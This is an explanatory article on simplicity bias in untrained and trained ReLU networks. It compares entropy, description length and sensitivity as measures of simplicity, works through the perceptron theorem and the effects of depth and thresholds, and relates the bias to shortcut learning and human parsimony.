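# Simplicity bias in ReLU networks: how it can produce shortcut solutions, and how it differs from human parsimony

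## What do "simple" and "low-entropy" mean for a function?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of artificial neural networks to fit data with simple functions, even when the same networks could compute far more complicated ones that fit just as well. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that the bias appears even before training. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), many in the field regard it as key to the success of neural networks. That paper builds on work tracing the bias to the ReLU, a common network component, and finds that the bias is poorly suited to some problems, including shortcut learning.

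Both reputations depend on what "simple" means, and researchers measure simplicity in several ways that do not agree. One measure, low entropy, is supported by a theorem. The name can be misleading because entropy here measures only how unevenly a function's outputs are distributed.

### Networks, Boolean functions and inductive bias

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, organized into layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, sums the results, adds another constant (the threshold) and applies an activation function to the total. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the activation function is max(0, x), which changes negative totals to 0 and leaves positive totals unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. For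 a yes-or-no question, the last unit outputs 1 if its total is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

If a single unit takes seven bits as input, with every weight set to 1 and the threshold set to −6, its total is above 0 only when all seven bits are 1. Seven ReLU units side by side, with suitable weights, can compute whether the number of 1s is odd.

Both of these are Boolean functions, which assign 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. A function's truth table lists all 2ⁿ strings with the output for each. With seven bits the table has 128 rows, so each function is a column of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. This setting is tiny compared with real applications, but it lets researchers see every function in full. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, used a network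 with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and checked that it could express almost all of these functions.

Now train such a network on 64 of the 128 rows and hide the rest. The hidden rows can take any values at all, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, fit the training data perfectly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out that a learner choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the hidden half. A learner that does better must have some tendency to pick one fitting function over another. That tendency is its inductive bias. (Engineers also call a unit's threshold its "bias", which is a different thing.)

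An experimenter can examine a network's inductive bias without training it by drawing the weights at random, recording which function the network computes, and repeating this about a hundred million times. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a random draw gives the function f. If simple functions turn up far more often than complicated ones, the untrained network has a simplicity bias under the experimenter's chosen measure of simplicity.

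### Entropy

Let p be the share of inputs for which f outputs 1. The entropy of f is

H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy H(f) equals 0 when f gives the same output everywhere and 1 when f outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) use this definition in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* and describe the quantity as essentially a measure of class imbalance. H(f) depends only on how many of the 128 outputs are 1, so shuffling the outputs among the inputs doesn't change it.

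In machine learning, the entropy of a prediction often means how unsure a classifier is about one input. H(f) describes the whole table, so a network can be completely certain about every input and still compute a function with H(f) = 1. H(f) is also unrelated to entropy in physics, which concerns heat and disorder in a physical system.

H(f) does track how many functions share a given degree of lopsidedness. Of the Boolean functions on seven bits, only one never outputs 1, 128 output 1 on exactly one input, 341,376 on exactly three, and about 2.4 × 10³⁷ on exactly half. Nearly all Boolean functions therefore have entropy close to 1, and a learner that picked functions uniformly at random would almost never produce a lopsided one.

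### Length of description

A more familiar idea is that a function is simple if someone can write it down briefly. For example, Mingard and colleagues (2019) define the Boolean complexity of f as the number of binary connectives, such as "and" and "or", in the shortest formula that expresses f. "Bit 1 and bit 2" has one connective, and "bit 1" has none.

Kolmogorov complexity is more general. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the truth table, so any regularity that a program can exploit makes the function simpler. The odd-or-even function has such a regularity. A program can generate its entire output column by starting with 0 and then, seven times, appending a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001, and so on.

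No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Changing the programming language can also change the value by up to a constant, which may not be small compared with a 128-bit table.

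So researchers use proxies, and the most common in this literature is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a file-compression method. The method reads the output column from left to right and cuts it into phrases, starting a new phrase whenever the current one stops repeating earlier material. A repetitive string yields few phrases. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the phrases reading forwards and backwards, take the average, and multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for 128 bits. A column of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones breaks into three phrases in either direction and scores 21. A constant column is assigned a score of 7.

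This proxy depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, even though that order is not part of the function. If the rows are scrambled, even a very regular function can produce a string that compresses about as poorly as noise. Valle Pérez and colleagues list the inputs in numerical order and argue that the effect is negligible for orderings that simple.

Formula length and Lempel-Ziv complexity both estimate a function's description complexity, which is the length of its shortest description. A pattern that lowers one estimate may not lower the other.

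### Sensitivity and Fourier frequency

Simplicity can also be measured by how often flipping one input bit changes a function's output. The sensitivity of f at an input is the number of bits for which this happens, and the average over all inputs is called the average sensitivity, or just sensitivity. It is 0 for a constant function and at most n. Some papers, such as *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), divide it by n to make the maximum 1. Their values must be multiplied by n before they can be compared with undivided ones.

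Fourier frequency turns out to be closely related. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, writes bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. Every Boolean function then has exactly one expression as a sum of products of its inputs, each product with its own coefficient. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The number of bits in a product plays the part of a frequency. A product of many bits flips sign whenever any of them changes, like a wave that oscillates quickly, while a single bit on its own responds to one change only. (With real-valued inputs, such as pixel brightness, frequency has its ordinary meaning: how fast the output oscillates as the input moves.)

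The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, so each square is that term's share of the function's total weight. For the majority vote, three quarters of the weight lies on single bits and one quarter on the product of three. The average frequency is therefore ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, which is also the function's average sensitivity. O'Donnell shows that the two averages are equal for every Boolean function, so a function with low average sensitivity is one whose weight lies mostly at low frequencies.

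Some researchers instead use the highest frequency present, which they call the degree. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) uses degree as a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Degree is a much stricter measure than the average, because a tiny coefficient on one long product is enough to raise it to the maximum.

### Four functions on seven bits

Four functions of seven bits show the differences. The first outputs 1 only when all the bits are 1. The second outputs 1 only on three arbitrary strings, say 0010110, 1011001 and 1100011. The third, "copy bit 1", outputs the first bit and ignores the other six. The fourth, parity, outputs 1 when the number of 1s is odd. The lengths in the table count connectives, excluding "not".

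| Function | Inputs with output 1 | Entropy H(f) | Length of rule | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bits are 1 | 1 of 128 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.11 |
| Three arbitrary inputs | 3 of 128 | 0.16 | at most 20 | 0.33 |
| Copy bit 1 | 64 of 128 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of all bits | 64 of 128 | 1 | 6 with "exclusive or"; at most 51 with only "and" and "or" | 7 |

"Copy bit 1" has the shortest rule in the table but the highest possible entropy. If simplicity were defined as low entropy, this function would be as complicated as a random column with 64 ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues make the same point with the string 101010…, and call entropy a "fundamental, though weak" measure of complexity. Sensitivity does count "copy bit 1" as simple, because its average sensitivity is 1, which an inequality in O'Donnell implies is the lowest possible for a function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often.

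Anyone who knows what an odd number is can state parity in one short sentence, yet parity has the maximum sensitivity, since flipping any bit always changes the answer. The length of its formula also depends on which connectives are allowed. For seven bits, six connectives are enough if "exclusive or" (one or the other, but not both) is allowed. With only "and" and "or", splitting the bits into a group of three and a group of four gives a formula with 51. Valle Pérez and colleagues measure formula length by writing a function as a list of alternatives, each a string of conditions joined by "and". In that format, no two of parity's 64 cases can be merged, and the formula needs 447 connectives.

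The function defined by the three arbitrary inputs has low entropy and low sensitivity, but a person would have to memorise those inputs. A bias towards short rules would disfavour such a function, but a bias towards low entropy would not.

Although the measures disagree, low entropy limits the other kinds of complexity. If f outputs its rarer value on only t inputs, it can be described by listing those inputs. Mingard and colleagues (2019) use this idea to prove that the shortest formula has fewer than 2nt connectives, which is fewer than 42 for three inputs out of 128. Sensitivity is limited for a similar reason. Each rare input has only n neighbours, so the average sensitivity cannot exceed 2nt/2ⁿ, which the three arbitrary inputs happen to reach exactly.

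A very simple function can still have maximum entropy, as "copy bit 1" does. This matters for any explanation based on entropy, because many tasks given to networks have roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers. On such a task, a preference for low entropy cannot by itself distinguish a sensible rule from a jumble with the same number of 1s, so the explanation needs some further preference.

It is less clear how much the disagreement matters in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the measures correlated across functions computed by random networks, though the measures differed in which regularities they detected. They leave open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world data.

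### Shortcuts and human parsimony

A shortcut is a solution that fits the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape.

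Human parsimony is people's preference for explanations that have few parts or can be stated briefly in concepts they already have. Psychologists call a version of it the simplicity principle, which *Perceptual estimation obeys Occam's razor* describes as the idea that people seek simple explanations of their sensory input. Here too, "simple" has rival definitions. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) list the number of unexplained causes, the length of the description, and a statistical penalty for explanations flexible enough to fit almost anything.

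### The argument as a chain

The explanation that leads from ReLU networks to shortcuts has five links, and the meaning of "simple" shifts along the way.

1. A ReLU network with random weights is more likely, on average, to compute any particular low-entropy function than any particular high-entropy one.
2. Low-entropy functions tend to be simple by other measures too, with short formulas and low sensitivity.
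3. Training keeps the preference. Among the many functions that fit the examples, it tends to arrive at one that random weights would have produced comparatively often.
4. Where a simple regularity fits the training data as well as the intended rule does, the network learns the regularity.
5. People would have chosen another rule from the same data, because their parsimony ranks the candidates differently. The network's solution then fails in cases where they expected it to work.

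## Why do untrained ReLU networks favour low-entropy functions?

The argument begins with networks that nobody has trained, and Mingard and colleagues take the smallest one first. A perceptron is a network with only an output unit, which reads the n input bits directly. Draw the weights at random, leave out the threshold, and let T be the number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1. Mingard and colleagues prove that every possible value of T is equally likely:

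P(T = t) = 2⁻ⁿ for t = 0, 1, …, 2ⁿ − 1.

T never reaches 2ⁿ because the all-zeros string always gives a sum of 0, which is not above 0. With seven bits, T equals 0 in one draw out of 128 on average, and 64 just as often. Tossing a coin for each of the 128 rows would give exactly 64 ones about 7% of the time, and no ones about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

The theorem requires only that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the probability of the draw unchanged, and that exact ties between sums of weights have probability zero. A normal distribution centred on 0 meets both conditions, as does a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The shape of the distribution does not otherwise affect T.

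### Why every count is equally likely

The proof splits the random draw of the weights into two steps, first their sizes and then their signs. The 2ⁿ choices of signs are equally likely, so if each gives a different value of T, then T is uniform.

With two bits and weights of size 2 and 1, there are only four cases. The input 00 gives a sum of 0 in all of them.

| Weights | Sum for 01 | Sum for 10 | Sum for 11 | T |
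|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| +2, −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −2, +1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

For any n, the weight sizes have 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one, and each subset has a different total. If S is the total of the sizes that received a plus sign, then T is the number of subset totals smaller than S.

We can match each input to a subset of the weights by starting with the plus-signed weights, whose sizes total S. For every 1 in the input, we remove the matching weight if it is in the set and add it if it isn't. Removing a plus-signed weight lowers the total by that weight's size, and adding a minus-signed one raises it by that weight's size. The new total is therefore S minus the perceptron's sum for that input, so the perceptron outputs 1 exactly when the new total is below S. The 2ⁿ inputs produce every subset exactly once, so the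 number of inputs with output 1 equals the number of subsets with totals below S.

So T is the position of S in the ranked list of totals, counting from 0. Each choice of signs gives a different S, so the 2ⁿ choices fill each of the 2ⁿ positions exactly once. With sizes 5, 3 and 1, for example, the totals are 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Giving plus signs to the 5 and the 1 makes S = 6, which has five totals below it. Accordingly, a perceptron with weights +5, −3 and +1 outputs 1 on five of the eight inputs.

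### One function and a class of functions

A uniform T does not yet favour any particular function. The preference appears when one counts how many functions share each value of T. A two-bit perceptron without a threshold can compute only six of the 16 Boolean functions:

| T | Functions | Entropy | Average probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | "bit 1 and not bit 2", "bit 2 and not bit 1" | 0.81 | 1/8 |
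| 2 | "copy bit 1", "copy bit 2" | 1 | 1/8 |
| 3 | "bit 1 or bit 2" | 0.81 | 1/4 |

Each value of T has probability 1/4, and the functions in that row share it. In general, if Fₜ is the set of functions with T = t that the perceptron can compute, and |Fₜ| is the size of that set, the average probability of a function in the set is

2⁻ⁿ / |Fₜ|.

Only one function never outputs 1, so its probability is 2⁻ⁿ. There are n functions that output 1 on exactly one input, and they share a total probability of 2⁻ⁿ. That input must contain exactly one 1, because if an input with several 1s has a positive weighted sum, at least one of those bits has a positive weight, and the perceptron also outputs 1 when only that bit is on. With seven bits, the constant function has probability 1/128, and the seven functions that output 1 on a single input average 1/896 each.

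The sets are much larger for middle values of T. With five bits, Mingard and colleagues found 370 different functions with T = 16 in ten billion draws, and there may be more. The constant function is therefore at least 370 times as likely as the average function that outputs 1 on half its inputs. The theorem proves only that T is uniform. Mingard and colleagues expect the middle sets always to be the largest, and the cases they could count support this well, but they give no formula for the sizes.

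It would be easy to conclude that a random perceptron usually computes a lopsided function, which is false. When T is uniform and n is large, the average entropy is the area under the entropy curve,

∫₀¹ H(p) dp = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72,

and half of all draws have an entropy above 0.81. For comparison, functions drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions on seven bits have an average entropy of about 0.994. The perceptron lowers the average, but the typical result is still a fairly even mixture of 0s and 1s.

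Random perceptrons produce low-entropy functions far more often than uniform sampling would, but still rarely, because each such function has a high probability and there are very few of them. A random seven-bit perceptron outputs 1 on at most three of its 128 possible inputs with probability 4/128, or about 3%. For a function chosen uniformly from all Boolean functions of seven bits, the probability is about 10⁻³³.

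A preference for low entropy is not enough to learn a rule. A procedure could pick T uniformly at random from 0 to 128, then place that many 1s at random in the truth table. Its preference for low entropy would be almost exactly the one in the theorem. If we keep only the tables that agree with 64 known rows, k of which contain a 1, each hidden row has a (k + 1)/66 chance of containing a 1, whatever pattern the known rows follow. If half of the known rows contain a 1, that chance is one half, which is no better than random guessing.

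Mingard called the bias in the theorem "fairly trivial" in the discussion below *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an informal online summary of his work. He added that it does not explain why the function with outputs 010101… appears more often than others with the same entropy.

### Preferences among functions with the same entropy

Regularity also affects a function's probability, separately from entropy. When Mingard and colleagues sampled a seven-bit perceptron 100 million times, the functions' probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude, and the highest probability at a given Lempel-Ziv complexity fell as the complexity rose. The seven most frequent functions with 64 ones were those that copy one of the seven bits. They have higher entropy than functions with 47 ones, but were more frequent than any of them because no function with 47 ones is so regular. All of these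 functions were far less frequent than the constant function.

Mingard and colleagues calculate that the probability of copying a bit is exactly 2⁻ⁿ/n! when the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. To copy a bit, the weight on that bit must be positive, all the others must be negative, and the positive weight must be larger than the combined size of the others. For five bits the probability is 1 in 3,840, about three times the average for functions with 16 ones. When the weights are drawn from a bell curve, they estimate from samples that it is about ten times the average. The constant function has a probability of 1 in 32 under both distributions. So the shape of the weight distribution can change the preference among functions with equal entropy, even though it has no effect on T.

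Adding a hidden layer strengthens the preference for particular simple functions, partly because the network can compute many more functions. A seven-bit perceptron with a threshold can compute about 8.4 billion functions, while a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units can compute all 3 × 10³⁸ Boolean functions of seven bits. Nearly all the additional functions have high entropy, so the probability of the high-entropy classes is divided among far more functions. If T, the number of ones in a function's outputs, stayed uniformly distributed, a constant function would be about 2.4 × 10³⁷ times as likely as the average function with 64 ones.

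Counting cannot explain why some functions with 64 ones are more probable than others. A perceptron computes a given function whenever its weights satisfy a certain list of inequalities, such as "the first weight is larger than the second and third combined". More complicated functions tend to need more inequalities that involve three or more weights. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that a longer list of these inequalities leaves a smaller region of possible weights, which makes the function less probable.

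A function defined by more inequalities can still occupy a larger region of parameter space, so counting inequalities alone may be misleading. In the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a reader with the username drocta worked through a perceptron with two inputs and a threshold. The function that always outputs 1 needs four inequalities, and "and" needs three. But when the two weights and the threshold are drawn uniformly from the same range, the constant function has probability 13/48, compared with 1/48 for "and" and 2/48 for "or". This doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns perceptrons without a threshold and only some kinds of inequality.

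Entropy only loosely predicts the probability of an individual function. In the same example, copying a bit has probability 2/48, twice that of "and", though "and" has lower entropy. The bias towards low entropy holds on average, and it becomes pronounced only when the sets of functions differ greatly in size.

In the same discussion, Mingard agreed that the evidence shows that high-probability functions are simple, but said that he and his colleagues do not claim that all simple functions have high probability. His example of a simple but improbable function was the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. An extreme case for a perceptron is "exclusive or", which no choice of weights can produce.

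How much of this proves a simplicity bias is disputed. Mingard and colleagues prove that a bias exists, whereas the general bound from algorithmic information theory assumes one. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* lists their work among "preliminary results" and states that a rigorous treatment is still lacking. It also questions the assumption that all functions should be equally likely. A random network builds its function out of random parts, so on this view a network without any bias would be surprising.

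### The effect of thresholds

Most networks have thresholds, which can push T towards its extremes. In the two-bit perceptron, for example, a tiny random threshold affects only the input 00, whose sum was exactly 0 and is now equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. A threshold with the same range as the weights affects all four inputs.

| T | No threshold | Tiny threshold | Threshold with the same range as the weights |
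|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 13/48 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/48 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 8/48 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/48 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/8 | 13/48 |

In the last column, the two constant functions together have more than half the probability. The average entropy is 0.66 in the first two columns and 0.40 in the last.

Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with seven bits. A tiny threshold halves the probability that T = 0, from 1/128 to 1/256, because the all-zero string now has an even chance of producing a 1. As the typical size of the threshold grows, that probability rises quickly and approaches one half. A large threshold outweighs the weighted sum, so the output is 1 everywhere if the threshold is positive and 0 everywhere if it is negative.

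### Inputs of −1 and +1

The theorem for the perceptron depends on writing the bits as 0 and 1. If they are written as −1 and +1 instead, every input has an opposite with all its signs flipped. Flipping the signs also flips the sign of the weighted sum, so without a threshold, exactly one input of each pair gives a 1. A seven-bit perceptron then outputs 1 for 64 of its 128 inputs (T = 64) in every draw of the weights. Its entropy is always 1, so the preference for low entropy disappears.

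A bit x with value 0 or 1 can be written as (1 + s)/2, where s is −1 or +1. The perceptron's weighted sum of the x values is then half the sum of all the weights, plus half the weighted sum of the s values. The first part is the same for every input, so writing bits as 0 and 1 gives the perceptron a random threshold even if none was added explicitly.

Mingard and colleagues regard this exception as a special case caused by the symmetry between opposite inputs, and they found no others. Adding ReLU layers or a threshold of reasonable size restores the preference for low entropy. But the exception shows that, at least in this small case, a preference for simple functions can exist without any preference for low-entropy ones. With five bits written as −1 and +1, every function the perceptron can compute has 16 ones, and therefore the same entropy, yet some are still much more likely than others.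 In their samples with this kind of input, the likelier functions again tended to have lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### Why depth strengthens the bias

ReLU layers restore the bias because their outputs are never negative. Even if a layer's inputs are centred on 0, its outputs have a positive average. The next layer's weighted sums therefore include a random term common to all inputs, as in a perceptron whose inputs are 0s and 1s.

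Mingard and colleagues prove a theorem about this effect for layers of infinite width, where the mathematics becomes simpler. Take any two inputs and look at the network's final sums for them, before the cut-off that turns each sum into a 0 or a 1. Over many random draws of the weights, the two sums have some correlation ρ. When ρ is 0, the inputs receive the same output half of the time, and when ρ is 1 they always do. Without thresholds, adding one ReLU layer changes the correlation to

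ρ_new = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π,

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the old ρ. The chance that the two inputs receive the same output is 1 − θ/π, calculated with the angle for the current correlation. The new correlation is always higher than the old one, unless the old one was already 1.

Strings with no 1s in common, such as 1000000 and 0100000, start with a correlation of 0. The formula then gives these values:

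| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation | Chance of the same output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 81% |

As more pairs agree, T spreads towards its two extremes. Its average stays the same, because each input is still equally likely to receive a 1 or a 0. Mingard and colleagues show that the expected entropy therefore never rises when a layer is added, and that it falls if any pair of inputs has a correlation below 1. This holds for any set of inputs, including ordinary numerical data.

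When the network has random thresholds, the theorem also depends on their typical size, measured by σ_b. If σ_b is greater than 1, the result holds for every added layer. If it is smaller, the proof guarantees the effect only once the network has enough layers. Adding layers without an activation function does not change the distribution of T, so depth has this effect only in combination with the nonlinearity.

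The theorem compares a network with a deeper one, so it does not determine how strong the bias is to begin with. For inputs of 0 and 1, the perceptron theorem gives that baseline. Mingard and colleagues also sampled finite networks with seven inputs and hidden layers of 64 units. As they added layers, the probabilities of T = 0 and T = 128 rose, but the distribution stayed fairly flat in the middle, so networks of moderate depth still produce many high-entropy functions.

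In very deep networks, the correlation between every pair of inputs approaches 1. The network then assigns almost the same sum to all inputs and computes a constant function, "always 0" or "always 1", each with probability close to one half. The bias towards low entropy is then as strong as it can be, but this hardly seems a useful kind of simplicity, because both functions ignore the input.

In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) reached the same limit by a different method. They studied untrained networks that sort data into two classes, with random noise centred on 0 as the data and no thresholds. For a fixed set of weights, a network's outputs vary from input to input around a centre, which changes with each random draw of the weights. Their measure of the bias, γ, is the variance of the centre across random weights divided by the variance of the outputs across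 inputs. Every network splits the data evenly when γ is 0 and puts all the data in one class when γ is infinite.

When γ = 1, every split is equally likely. A perceptron with many inputs coded as 0 and 1 has this value, which also explains why its T is uniform. For centred noise, the correlation formula gives γ of about 0.47 with one ReLU layer, 0.98 with two and 1.5 with three. An even split is therefore still the most likely outcome after one layer, as Francazi and colleagues found, and lopsided splits become the most likely only from the third layer on. They prove that γ grows without limit as depth increases. Moving the data far enough from 0 has the same effect even with one hidden layer, so how engineers prepare the inputs can matter as much as the number of layers.

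Untrained networks also tend to produce lopsided outputs on images. Mingard and colleagues found this bias in four-layer convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, using sets of 100 handwritten digits or small photographs. Francazi and colleagues gave photographs of cats and dogs to a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group of units. Most random draws of the weights put nearly all or nearly none of the photographs in the "dog" class. The effect was stronger with real images because their pixels are correlated. Neither class had an advantage overall, since redrawing the weights could turn a network that labelled everything "dog" into one that labelled everything "cat".

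## Does the bias come from ReLU?

Low entropy is a weak kind of simplicity, and the theorems about it don't settle whether random networks also favour functions with short descriptions, or how much of the preference for simplicity depends on ReLU. Experiments since 2018 suggest that random networks do favour functions with short descriptions, and that they can do so without ReLU. But large weights can remove most of this preference in networks with several other activation functions, while a plain ReLU network keeps it however large its weights are.

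### A limit on the probability of complex functions

The theoretical case for a bias towards short descriptions comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies how briefly a computer program can describe an object. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, such as the folding of an RNA sequence into a shape. For a neural network, the procedure takes a list of weights and returns the function that the network computes with them. If the inputs are random, the probability of a function f should satisfy, approximately,

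P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) − b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of f's description complexity, such as its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants a and b depend on the procedure but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on f's probability.

Someone who knows the procedure can run it on every possible input, tabulate how often each output appears, and give shorter code words to the more common outputs. A standard method gives an output of probability P a code word of about 1 − log₂ P bits, so an output that appears once in 1,024 draws gets a code word of about 11 bits. Anyone with the table can recover the output from its code word. A common output therefore always has a short description, so a complex output must be rare.

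This description is short only for someone who already has the procedure, so the procedure must be much simpler than a typical output. Dingle and colleagues add four more conditions. The procedure must be nonlinear, have a large number of outputs, and have far more inputs than outputs. It also must not produce mainly strings like the digits of π, which a short program can print but a compression method fails to shorten.

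Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. The length of the instructions for simulating a network grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, whereas a typical Boolean function takes about 2ⁿ bits to describe. The instructions are therefore much shorter than the function's description when n is large. But with seven inputs, a typical function takes only 128 bits, and a program that simulates a network is probably longer than that. Applying the bound to such small networks is an extrapolation, although Dingle and colleagues conjecture that it works well beyond the range where they can prove it.

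A procedure that isn't itself simple can be strongly biased without favouring simple outputs. In one test, Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit strings by a fixed 32 × 32 table of random +1s and −1s, then thresholded each sum to 0 or 1. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the bias was strong, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The table had 1,024 random entries, enough to favour arbitrary strings. When they built the table from shifted copies of one very regular row, simple outputs became more likely.

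Even when every condition holds, the bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. Suppose a network computed all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits equally often. Each would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸, which is about the limit for the most complex functions and far below the limit for simple ones. The network would satisfy the bound without being biased. The argument implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple, but as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that a procedure is biased.

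Simple functions can also be rare, because the bound is only an upper limit on their probability, which can be far lower. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, found that the outputs furthest below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. They tested this on a perceptron and other systems.

None of the bound's conditions involves ReLU. If the bound applies to ReLU networks, it also applies to networks with other nonlinear activation functions, so only experiments or more specific theorems can show which of these networks are strongly biased.

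### Seven-bit ReLU networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled their network of seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units up to ten billion times. They ranked the functions by how often each appeared, and found that the function in position r had a probability of about

1 / (128 r ln 2) ≈ 1 / (89 r).

The tenth most common function was therefore about a tenth as likely as the most common one. If this pattern continued through all 2¹²⁸ functions, the probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only the first ten or so orders of magnitude, so the rest of the range is extrapolated.

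They then compared probability with Lempel-Ziv complexity across 100 million draws. Every high-probability function had low complexity. As complexity increased, the highest probability at each level fell roughly exponentially, as the bound predicts. Measuring complexity by formula length or sensitivity gave similar results. The results changed very little when they drew the weights from a bell curve or a uniform distribution, or varied the typical size of the weights.

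Entropy alone might produce this pattern, because columns of mostly 0s or mostly 1s compress well. To test this, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a slightly smaller network on functions with entropy 1, meaning equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Its error rate still varied considerably and tended to rise with the function's complexity. Differences in entropy therefore can't explain this variation, although the test involved training as well as the initial bias.

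In their samples, going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, most likely because the network could express more of them. Going from two to eight shifted the distribution back towards simpler functions.

They also tried a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 small photographs. There are too many possible functions on photographs to list, so they looked at how random networks labelled this set. They measured a labelling's complexity by the share of photographs that a small change could move into the other class. Labellings with a low share were more probable. This extends the result to a more realistic network, but only on a sample of inputs and with a rather different notion of simplicity.

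### Changing the components

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared many kinds of untrained network. Most took two numbers between −1 and 1 and returned one number. The researchers drew the weights and thresholds at random and evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs. They plotted the 4,096 outputs as shades of grey, giving an image of the function that may show a smooth gradient or something close to television static.

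They measured the complexity of each picture in three ways:

- **Fourier frequency.** They split the picture into waves and averaged the frequencies, giving stronger waves more weight.
- **Polynomial order.** They did the same with a standard family of polynomials, the Chebyshev polynomials, in which higher orders have more bends.
- **Compressibility.** They rounded the outputs to ten levels and counted the phrases that a Lempel-Ziv method needed.

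The three measures agreed closely. The researchers rescaled the observed values of each one to run from 0 to 1, so "low complexity" here means low compared with the other networks in the study.

Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity. Changing the parts of the network gave these results:

| Component | What it does | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Changes negative totals to 0 | Low at every depth and weight size |
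| GELU, Swish, SELU | Close relatives of ReLU | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | An S-shaped curve, a bump and a wave | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Width | Sets the number of units per layer | No effect |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales each layer's totals to a mean of 0 and a fixed spread | Weight size no longer matters |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | Very low at any depth, for every activation function |
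| Gating | Multiplies a layer's outputs by a second set of values between 0 and 1 | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

ReLU is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low-complexity bias. Deep tanh networks become complex because they stack nonlinear steps, but residual connections keep them simple by letting the signal bypass those steps. A ReLU network with gating can become complex.

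In the entropy theorem, adding ReLU layers pushes a network towards a constant function, whereas here depth made almost no difference to ReLU networks. These results are compatible because the compression measure divides each network's own range of outputs into ten levels, however narrow that range is, so it cannot detect a drift towards a constant. The theorem concerns the outputs after the final cut-off at 0, where such a drift changes how many inputs get a 1.

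### Why weight size doesn't matter for ReLU

For any positive number c,

max(0, cx) = c · max(0, x).

Multiplying all of a ReLU unit's weights and its threshold by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. In a network with three layers of weights and no thresholds, doubling every weight therefore makes the final output eight times as large for every input. The picture has the same contours as before, and the same outputs are above 0, so the network computes the same yes-or-no function.

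If the network has thresholds, the scaling is exact only if they grow by the same factors as the signals that reach them, which are two, four and eight in this example. Teney and colleagues enlarged only the weights, which made the thresholds relatively less important, but they found that the size of the thresholds had no effect on complexity.

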